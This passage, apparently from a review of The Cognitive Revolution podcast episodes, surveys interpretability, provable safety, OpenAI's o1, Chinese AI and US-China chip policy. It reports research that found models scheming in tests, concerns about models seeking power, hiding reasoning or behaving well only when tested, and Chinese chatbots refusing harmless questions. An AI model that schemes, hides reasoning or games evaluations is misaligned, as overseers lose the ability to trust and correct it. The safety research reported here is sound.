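4. In its basic form, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁. The squared term grows when the copy loses information, the other term grows when many entries of *f* are active, and λ sets the balance between them.

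Each entry of *f* is a feature. Researchers, or another language model, label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. They can also test the label by changing the feature. The decoder assigns every feature a direction *v* in the original list of numbers, so replacing *x* with *x* + *av* turns the feature up by an amount *a*. Anthropic turned up one feature to make "Golden Gate Claude", which kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing a feature gives better evidence than a label alone because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

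The method requires a lot of computation. McGrath said that an autoencoder for a single point in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 might reasonably have 12 billion parameters, and that there are 96 points worth covering, for a total of about 1.15 trillion parameters, or 144 times the size of the model. Running a model on the copy, *x̂*, instead of the original, *x*, recovers around 95% of its performance by the usual measure. McGrath said the missing part could be the difference between a $10 million model and a $1 million one.

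Sceptics have long doubted that people could understand what is inside these models. Bau said that many expect knowledge to be "unimaginably diffuse". He cited his group's experiments in response, but added that some of the relations between facts had turned out to be complicated. McGrath thought the sceptics had gradually weakened their position, first saying that models contained no meaningful concepts, then that the concepts were unimportant, and now that a few subtle ones would remain out of reach. He knew of no important feature that researchers had failed to understand after a sustained effort. But researchers can study only the features that an autoencoder finds, and it could miss a concept that matters for safety.

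McGrath also addressed the objection that further training will always be a cheaper way to change a model. He compared further training to breeding wheat by trial and error, and interpretability to genetic engineering.

Goodfire has since grown quickly. It released autoencoders for two Llama models in January 2025, one with 70 billion parameters, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* reports that the technique now works on models with 671 billion. When Balsam and McGrath returned for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and a couple of its customers had discovered it through the 2024 episode. McGrath had hoped in 2024 that interpretability would extract new knowledge from scientific models. By the second interview, Goodfire had found that a model for predicting Alzheimer's disease relied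 on the length of DNA fragments, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Complete explanations of large models are still a long way off. Ortega, Bloom and many colleagues (2025), including Bau, Todd and McGrath, set out the field's open problems.

### Safety by proof

Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. In July 2024, they discussed a paper they had co-written, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?* The approach uses a mathematical world model to describe how the system affects its surroundings and a mathematical safety specification to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

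One example on the show was a self-driving car. Its world model might describe how cars and pedestrians move and how brakes work on a wet road. The specification might require the probability of a collision on any trip to stay below some small number, and the verifier would have to prove that the car's software meets that requirement.

The obvious objection is that the proof applies only to the world model. If the model's probabilities can be wrong by as much as δ, a proof that the risk in the model is at most ε guarantees only that the real risk is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the bound on the real risk is about one in a hundred, however rigorous the proof.

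The paper responds that building a good enough world model is a hard technical problem with several possible solutions, and that the main alternatives to the approach are inadequate. The conversation also covered how far a world model needs to extend and whether keeping a system narrow can make it safer. Narrowness is a reasonable answer for a car, but a much less convincing one for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its advice.

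The paper's lead author, David Dalrymple, ran Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme based on these ideas. By July 2026 he had left it and no longer thought that the world would coordinate on using AI safely, as he explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He now puts more hope in well-behaved AI systems that recognise shared values and defend one another, though he still considers verified software essential.

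Software is also where proof has advanced most. The physicist Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI could write code with a proof of its correctness in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The world-model problem is far smaller in software because programming languages have exact rules, unlike physical settings such as a street.

### How o1 works and what Labenz made of it

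OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024. They were the first widely available reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, and training strengthens whatever tends to score highly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, had no inside knowledge of the method but guessed that OpenAI had started from GPT-4o and mainly rewarded final results, perhaps with some credit for good intermediate steps.

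In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI said that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The o1 figures are for the full model, which came out in December. The preview available in September scored about 45% on a single attempt.

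Labenz recorded emergency episodes with two outside groups that had tested o1 before its release, Apollo and the startup Haize Labs. In *Red Teaming o1 Part 2/2*, he said that AI progress had "clearly not plateaued" and that o1 could match or beat experts in many areas. He also found the model harder to trick into breaking its rules, mainly because it was better at reasoning about what it should and shouldn't do. He still thought AI was in a "sweet spot", very useful and not yet very dangerous, but doubted this would last much longer.

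Labenz thought OpenAI had done "a pretty good job" of testing. The outside groups had a few weeks, which he considered reasonable for full-time teams that had already built their tests, though he would have liked them to have more time for open-ended exploration. He was especially pleased that they could speak frankly, since OpenAI had removed him from its GPT-4 programme for consulting others. Hobbhahn said OpenAI had encouraged Apollo to be honest and had given it a lot of control over its part of the published safety report. But he also said Apollo had not had time to find out what o1 could do with better tools, so it could not be confident about the model's limits.

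Apollo concluded in September that o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that its developers or users do not share), but not for scheming that could cause a catastrophe. In December, it concluded that o1 and several other leading models sometimes schemed in its tests.

People disagree about how much this shows. Hobbhahn called the September tests "fairly toy" and said they measured whether the model could scheme, not whether it would. He thought o1 almost never would, and he wasn't very worried about it. He was worried about later models, which companies would train on the results of tasks that last days or weeks. More money, more power and fewer restrictions help with almost any long task, so a model trained this way may learn to seek them and to hide it.

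Labenz told Hobbhahn that AI accelerationists might argue that the models refuse bad goals, and that perhaps we should be glad if they resist developers who are less ethical than they are. Hobbhahn said he could accept this if people agreed on the right goal and knew how to give it to a model, but they don't. In January, Labenz questioned whether Apollo's results depended on the model believing things it had reason to doubt. This makes the tests less realistic, but it is hardly reassuring, because a model that recognized such tests could behave well in them regardless of what it would do elsewhere.

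### The January 2025 review

Labenz looked back on the year in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI AMA*, shortly after OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3. He was most surprised by how unevenly AI had improved. Models were beating people with doctorates on hard questions in their own fields, yet could not reliably put an event in a calendar. He had expected more progress on simple errands and less on difficult reasoning. Memory and visual perception had also improved more slowly than he expected.

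His favourite example was a game of noughts and crosses. X has a top corner, O has the bottom corner on the same side, and it is X's turn. X can force a win by taking the other top corner. O must then block between the two, and X takes the last corner, threatening two lines at once. Almost every model he tried, including OpenAI's $200-a-month o1 pro, got this wrong. They tended to repeat the familiar statement that perfect play always ends in a draw. One gave the right answer after pages of reasoning that made no sense.

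On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples, o3 scored 75% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used 57 million tokens per puzzle instead of 330,000, which at o1's price of $60 per million tokens is about $3,400 a puzzle instead of $20. Labenz wanted to know how the system picked its final answer. A majority vote works when many attempts can arrive at the same number, but it can't pick the best of 1,000 essays. He therefore expected models to improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

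OpenAI had also published a safety method called deliberative alignment. The model reads the relevant part of OpenAI's rules, reasons about a request and answers it, and a second copy scores the answer against the same rules. OpenAI then trains the model on the best examples with the rules removed, so that it learns to apply them from memory. OpenAI shows the scoring copy only the answer, because penalising suspicious reasoning might teach the model to hide it. Labenz liked the method's speed, but the models' rate of following the rules was only in the high nineties per cent. At 98%, a million difficult requests would produce 20,000 failures, whereas the 99.999% he would want for critical uses would produce ten. He also noted that the paper contained almost nothing about what the rules should be, or about models that form goals of their own.

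His expectation about checkable subjects has held up well. In January 2025, he cited research in which AI systems beat human experts when both had two hours for a task, but faltered on longer ones. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In April 2026, on The Intelligence Horizon Podcast's *Success without Dignity?*, Labenz said that reinforcement learning was "now clearly working" and that AI was no longer just imitating people. He had become a little more optimistic that developers might build "robustly good" AIs, but still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 90%.

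## Chinese AI, Situational Awareness and US-China competition

Labenz had tried to follow Chinese AI through blogs but found it hard to judge how good it was. In March 2024, he recorded The Cognitive Revolution's *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, an interview with a tech worker in Beijing who writes as "L-squared". She grew up in London, had worked in China for about five years, and stayed anonymous out of caution.

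She said China had no clear leader among its AI developers. Alibaba had invested in at least five startups and was probably steering them towards its own cloud service. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had also built models, professors at Tsinghua University had started Moonshot and Zhipu, and Kai-Fu Lee, formerly of Google China, had founded another company. Some people in the industry complained that so many developers were wasting scarce chips. Nobody mentioned DeepSeek, which became the most famous Chinese developer within a year.

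The Chinese models were better than Labenz had expected. On a user-voted leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 ranked about level with the original GPT-4, then a year old, and he concluded that the United States was not years ahead. L-squared found the Chinese chatbots useful, though they sometimes refused harmless questions, probably because of a keyword filter. She said Chinese developers depended heavily on open designs from abroad. In a presentation to the premier, the Beijing Academy of AI had named this dependence as one of the country's three main challenges.

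On paper, China regulated chatbots more strictly than the United States did. Companies had to test samples of their training data and their models' answers, mostly for political content, and register before serving the public. Only about 40 services had approval, and she suspected that many more were operating without it. She saw less research in China than in the West on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to tie the scaling of their models to safety tests, but no top Chinese lab had. She thought this was understandable because the Chinese companies were still trying to catch up. This soon began to change, at least on paper, when Zhipu signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set.

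### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays about the race to general AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. The computing power used to train the best models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms had added about as much again. Together they multiply "effective compute" by 10 a year, or by 10⁵ = 100,000 over the five years from GPT-4's training in 2022 to 2027.
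2. A jump of about that size separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high-school student. Another such jump, along with improvements that turn chatbots into agents, made general AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
3. General AI could do AI research. Companies might run the equivalent of 100 million researchers and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, which would lead to AI far more capable than people.
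4. Whoever had such AI first would gain a decisive military advantage. Yet American labs guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal both their methods and their models' weights.
5. The US government would therefore have to step in by 2027 or 2028 with a national project. A lead of a year or two would leave time to make the technology safe, after which the United States could offer other countries a share of the benefits.

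The early steps extend measured trends, but the third is much more speculative because AI researchers would still need chips to run their experiments. Labenz said in November that this might limit the speed. With a year to go, the forecast for 2027 looks far less outlandish than it did to many readers in 2024.

Labenz called the programme the "Leopold plan" and asked Samo Burja, founder of the research firm Bismarck Analysis, to respond to it in the September 2024 episode *AI Live Players*. Burja said China would not believe the plan's last step, the offer to share benefits. The United States had let Germany and Japan rebuild after 1945 because it needed them against the Soviet Union, and it had no such reason to help China. He asked who "we" were in the claim that "we" would solve alignment, and doubted that government committees could do it. He also thought the government could keep secrets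 from China only by keeping them from Americans. Guarding a few laboratories does not require policing the whole internet, but Burja expected the secrets to leak eventually, and officials would then have to hunt down every copy.

He conceded that slowing China down might make sense if superintelligence was five years away, but said it would start a dangerous conflict for nothing if superintelligence was 20 or 200 years away. Burja offered to bet anyone that it was not five years away, partly because agents at the time kept becoming incoherent. That bet would run until September 2029 and looks much riskier now that agents often finish a day's programming work.

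Burja wanted the United States to compete with China over who could get richer faster. He recommended cheap energy, better science funding and a special economic zone for chip factories, with the government as a customer. He wanted this support for the factories because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had found production in America about 50% more expensive. He was most afraid of AI that militaries train to win battles, and he warned against building it.

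### Labenz's fear of a race

Labenz calls himself a China dove. He would not want to live under the Chinese government and condemns its theft of American technology, but he thinks AI is far more likely to destroy the world than China is to make his grandchildren speak Chinese. He supports subsidies for American chip factories. He opposes the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, because he thinks China can only see the controls as an attempt to hold it down.

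In August 2024 he explained a less obvious worry to the journalist Robert Wright in The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding"*. Language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text. He said that if Chinese researchers could not get enough chips for such models, they might instead build something more like AlphaGo, trained to win wars and with no grasp of human values. Public evidence since then suggests otherwise, because DeepSeek and its rivals have built language models much like the American ones, though military projects would be secret.

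Labenz also saw Meta's release of Llama's weights as an "olive branch", because it gave China a benefit that nobody could later withdraw. Wright was surprised that China hawks did not object. He could not see the point of denying China the best chips if an American company gave away what it had made with them.

That November, Labenz took part in a war game at a conference in Berkeley, which Kokotajlo helped to organise. It was set in 2027, with OpenAI slightly ahead of China and AI improving itself. Labenz played the safety teams, the press and the public. He demanded a speed limit, but the player representing OpenAI refused because China would catch up. China, seeing that it would soon have no options, went to war over Taiwan. The players put the American chance of winning between a third and two thirds. The US president then handed control of the military to the AI, which won. A secret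 dice roll at the start of the game had determined that the AI was trustworthy.

The game lasted four hours, and its turning points depended on dice and the players' guesses, so it is better evidence of what people at the conference feared than of what governments would do. Labenz had a more informative exchange with a former national security official who presented a plan to hold China back. When Labenz asked how China would respond, the official admitted he had no good answer.

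### Whether the controls slow China

In March, L-squared gave Labenz the best answer he heard to his doubts about the controls. He had said the quality of Chinese models suggested they were not working. She replied that critics needed more patience. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips before the rules took effect and could still rent chips in foreign data centres. The stockpiles would run out while Western developers moved on to better hardware, so the full effect would show only after two or three years. Labenz agreed that he had been too impatient.

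Burja thought the export controls had come too late. He said they might have kept China out of advanced chipmaking if imposed in 2010, but now they worked as a subsidy for Chinese chip designers, who only had to beat the weakened chips Nvidia could legally sell in China rather than its best ones.

Labenz argued that the chip export controls had come too early. When demand grows exponentially, most of the sales are still to come, so the United States could have waited and kept the option of a ban as a threat. If China's purchases doubled every year for five years, they would total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, and a ban that began after the third year would still stop 24 of them, or 77%. But China could keep training models on the other seven, and buyers who saw the ban coming would stock up, as Chinese companies did. The delay would also do more harm if the decisive years were as close as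 Aschenbrenner thought.

On November 20, 2024, DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model, just under ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Labenz tried it and thought o1 was still better. He could not rule out theft but guessed that DeepSeek had good researchers who had probably been working on the idea already. The finished model, R1, came out in January 2025 with open weights and roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed.

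R1 was weaker evidence than that, because DeepSeek trained its underlying model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export rules, and the United States banned its export to China a year later. R1 therefore showed what a very good team could do with chips sold before the rules tightened, much as L-squared had described. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

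L-squared's forecast of a widening gap has done less well. In March 2024, the best Chinese model on Labenz's leaderboard was about a year behind. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The two gaps were measured differently, and neither measurement counts American labs' unreleased models, but they give no sign that the gap has widened.

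For most of that time, one of the two ways around the controls that she described remained open to Chinese companies. When she spoke, the US government had drafted a rule that would require American cloud providers to record foreign customers' large training runs and could let the government cut off customers from certain countries. But no US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad until November 2026. The small gap is weak evidence that chips no longer matter, because the controls left such a large opening for so long.

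Some evidence also supports Burja's view. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for China, as Beijing pushed them towards domestic suppliers. China was therefore restricting its own access to American chips, in addition to the US ban.

### Chips and the risk of war over Taiwan

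Wright thought the argument about speed left out a bigger danger. In August he had compared the controls to the oil embargo that helped lead Japan to attack Pearl Harbor. He made a more precise case in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, released at Thanksgiving 2024.

A few years earlier, both China and the West got their best AI chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. An invasion would almost certainly have shut those factories down, because even if they survived the fighting, Western suppliers could stop servicing the machines. Both sides would have lost their supply of chips, so both had a reason to avoid war. US export controls cut China off from the best chips anyway, so it had less to lose from a war. If Chinese leaders also came to believe that AI would soon decide which country was dominant, they would have a reason to destroy the factories to stop the US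 from becoming dominant. Wright said he never heard this discussed among foreign policy experts. Labenz had heard it in AI circles, but only from a minority.

The reasoning is sound, but it does not show how large the effect is. Wright himself listed other deterrents, including sanctions and China's already troubled economy. Labenz added that China would also lose Taiwan's ordinary chips, which make up much of the world's supply. The controls have removed one of several reasons for peace, and nobody on the show could say how much it had mattered to China's leaders.

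### The case for Trump

Days before the 2024 election, Labenz released two debates with supporters of Donald Trump. In the first part of The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?*, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that voters should ask which candidate would be better for innovation, because its benefits compound over time. He expected Kamala Harris's plan to cap drug prices to prevent the development of many new medicines, but he thought AI policy could easily matter more than everything else. Hammond sat on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration. The forum post *The EA case for Trump* quotes him as writing that the people preparing for a second Trump term took general AI and its risks seriously. Trump had called very powerful AI "alarming and scary", but said it would be scarier if China built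 it first.

Labenz agreed that AI policy was important but said he had no idea what Trump's would be. He was mainly worried about rare disasters, such as a nuclear war, in which one person's judgment could decide the outcome. He voted for Harris because he wanted a steady hand, though her statements on China also depressed him.

His second guest, Joshua Steinman, had run cyber policy on the National Security Council throughout Trump's first term. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?*, Steinman said that the arms race already existed and called it "the physics of the environment". He argued that China's rulers had stolen more than a trillion dollars' worth of American intellectual property and regarded the United States as an enemy. After Labenz asked him several times how he would reach a stable future with AI, Steinman eventually answered that he would keep up the pressure on the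 Chinese Communist Party and move chip production to the United States. Labenz also wanted some chip production in America, but he said this was one move in an arms race, not a plan for ending it.

Steinman and Labenz were both afraid of swarms of small autonomous weapons. Labenz was willing to send China advanced chips to build trust, and Steinman asked whether he wanted two countries to have such weapons instead of one. Labenz said he wanted the two powers to act more like one party. He never really answered the question, because China would get the chips at once and the trust might never develop. As Labenz pointed out, Steinman had invested in companies that make military technology, so he had a financial interest in the answer.

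Trump has not followed Steinman's advice very closely. In April 2025 he raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, which fits Labenz's fear that he would escalate. But the two governments then agreed to a truce, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a far better chip than the rules had allowed, in return for 25% of the revenue.

### Is China racing for general AI?

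Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China wants the same thing. L-squared had seen little sign of this in the Chinese government, which talked about productivity, jobs and political stability much as other governments did. The government's main AI initiative of 2024 aimed to spread the technology to more industries.

Mowshowitz made a similar inference from the fact that TSMC's factories in Taiwan were still standing, and Labenz repeated it to Wright. Mowshowitz argued that China could easily wreck the factories, and would have done so if its leaders believed what the heads of American labs believe about general AI. He concluded that they did not yet really believe it. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a government could expect general AI soon and still think a war would be worse. Steinman told Labenz to judge China by what it did, and cited its plan to triple its power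 output. Labenz answered that a country with so many poor people has plenty of other uses for electricity.

Some Chinese companies are clearly racing. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was general AI. But the government has mostly emphasized adoption, including in a national plan it published in August 2025. American policy could change this. Wright feared that Beijing would read the essays by Aschenbrenner and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both essays proposed that democracies use a lead in AI to make their rivals accept a deal, but neither spelled out the terms. A government that expects an ultimatum has a good reason to start racing.

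### Could anyone check an agreement?

Wright wanted the two countries to repair their relationship first. China would promise not to invade Taiwan or stage threatening exercises there during the president's term. The United States would stop sending Taiwan weapons, discourage provocative visits and give up sanctions over human rights. He thought each country might then let the other's inspectors into its data centres. He admitted that the proposal was vague. Taiwan would also have to accept a lot, because it would be trusting a private promise that expires when the president's term ends.

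Labenz liked the idea but thought compliance would be hard to verify, because nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Even if both governments were frightened of AI, each would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. He imagined researchers from both countries working together on a Pacific island with its own reactor and no internet connection, but that would not show what either country was doing at home.

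Steinman thought written agreements with China were worthless. When Labenz brought up Ronald Reagan's arms treaties, Steinman credited the cuts to the Soviet Union's economic collapse and military overstretch. Soviet weakness surely helped, but the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, also let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. Burja mentioned the ban on germ weapons, which he said scientists on both sides had ignored. In fact the United States had already given up its programme, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own, and the treaty had no inspections. The two cases suggest that an agreement on AI would depend on inspection, which is harder for computing than for missiles because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a weapon.

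On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the one agreement that the two countries reached, and it included no means of verification. Labenz told Wright that it was "the absolute minimum" but worth celebrating. In March, he had told L-squared that the two leaders had already promised to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. She doubted it, and when he looked it up he found that they had only agreed to keep talking.

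That autumn, Labenz said he had no satisfactory plan of his own and would invite more experts on China. His guests in 2025 included Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing.
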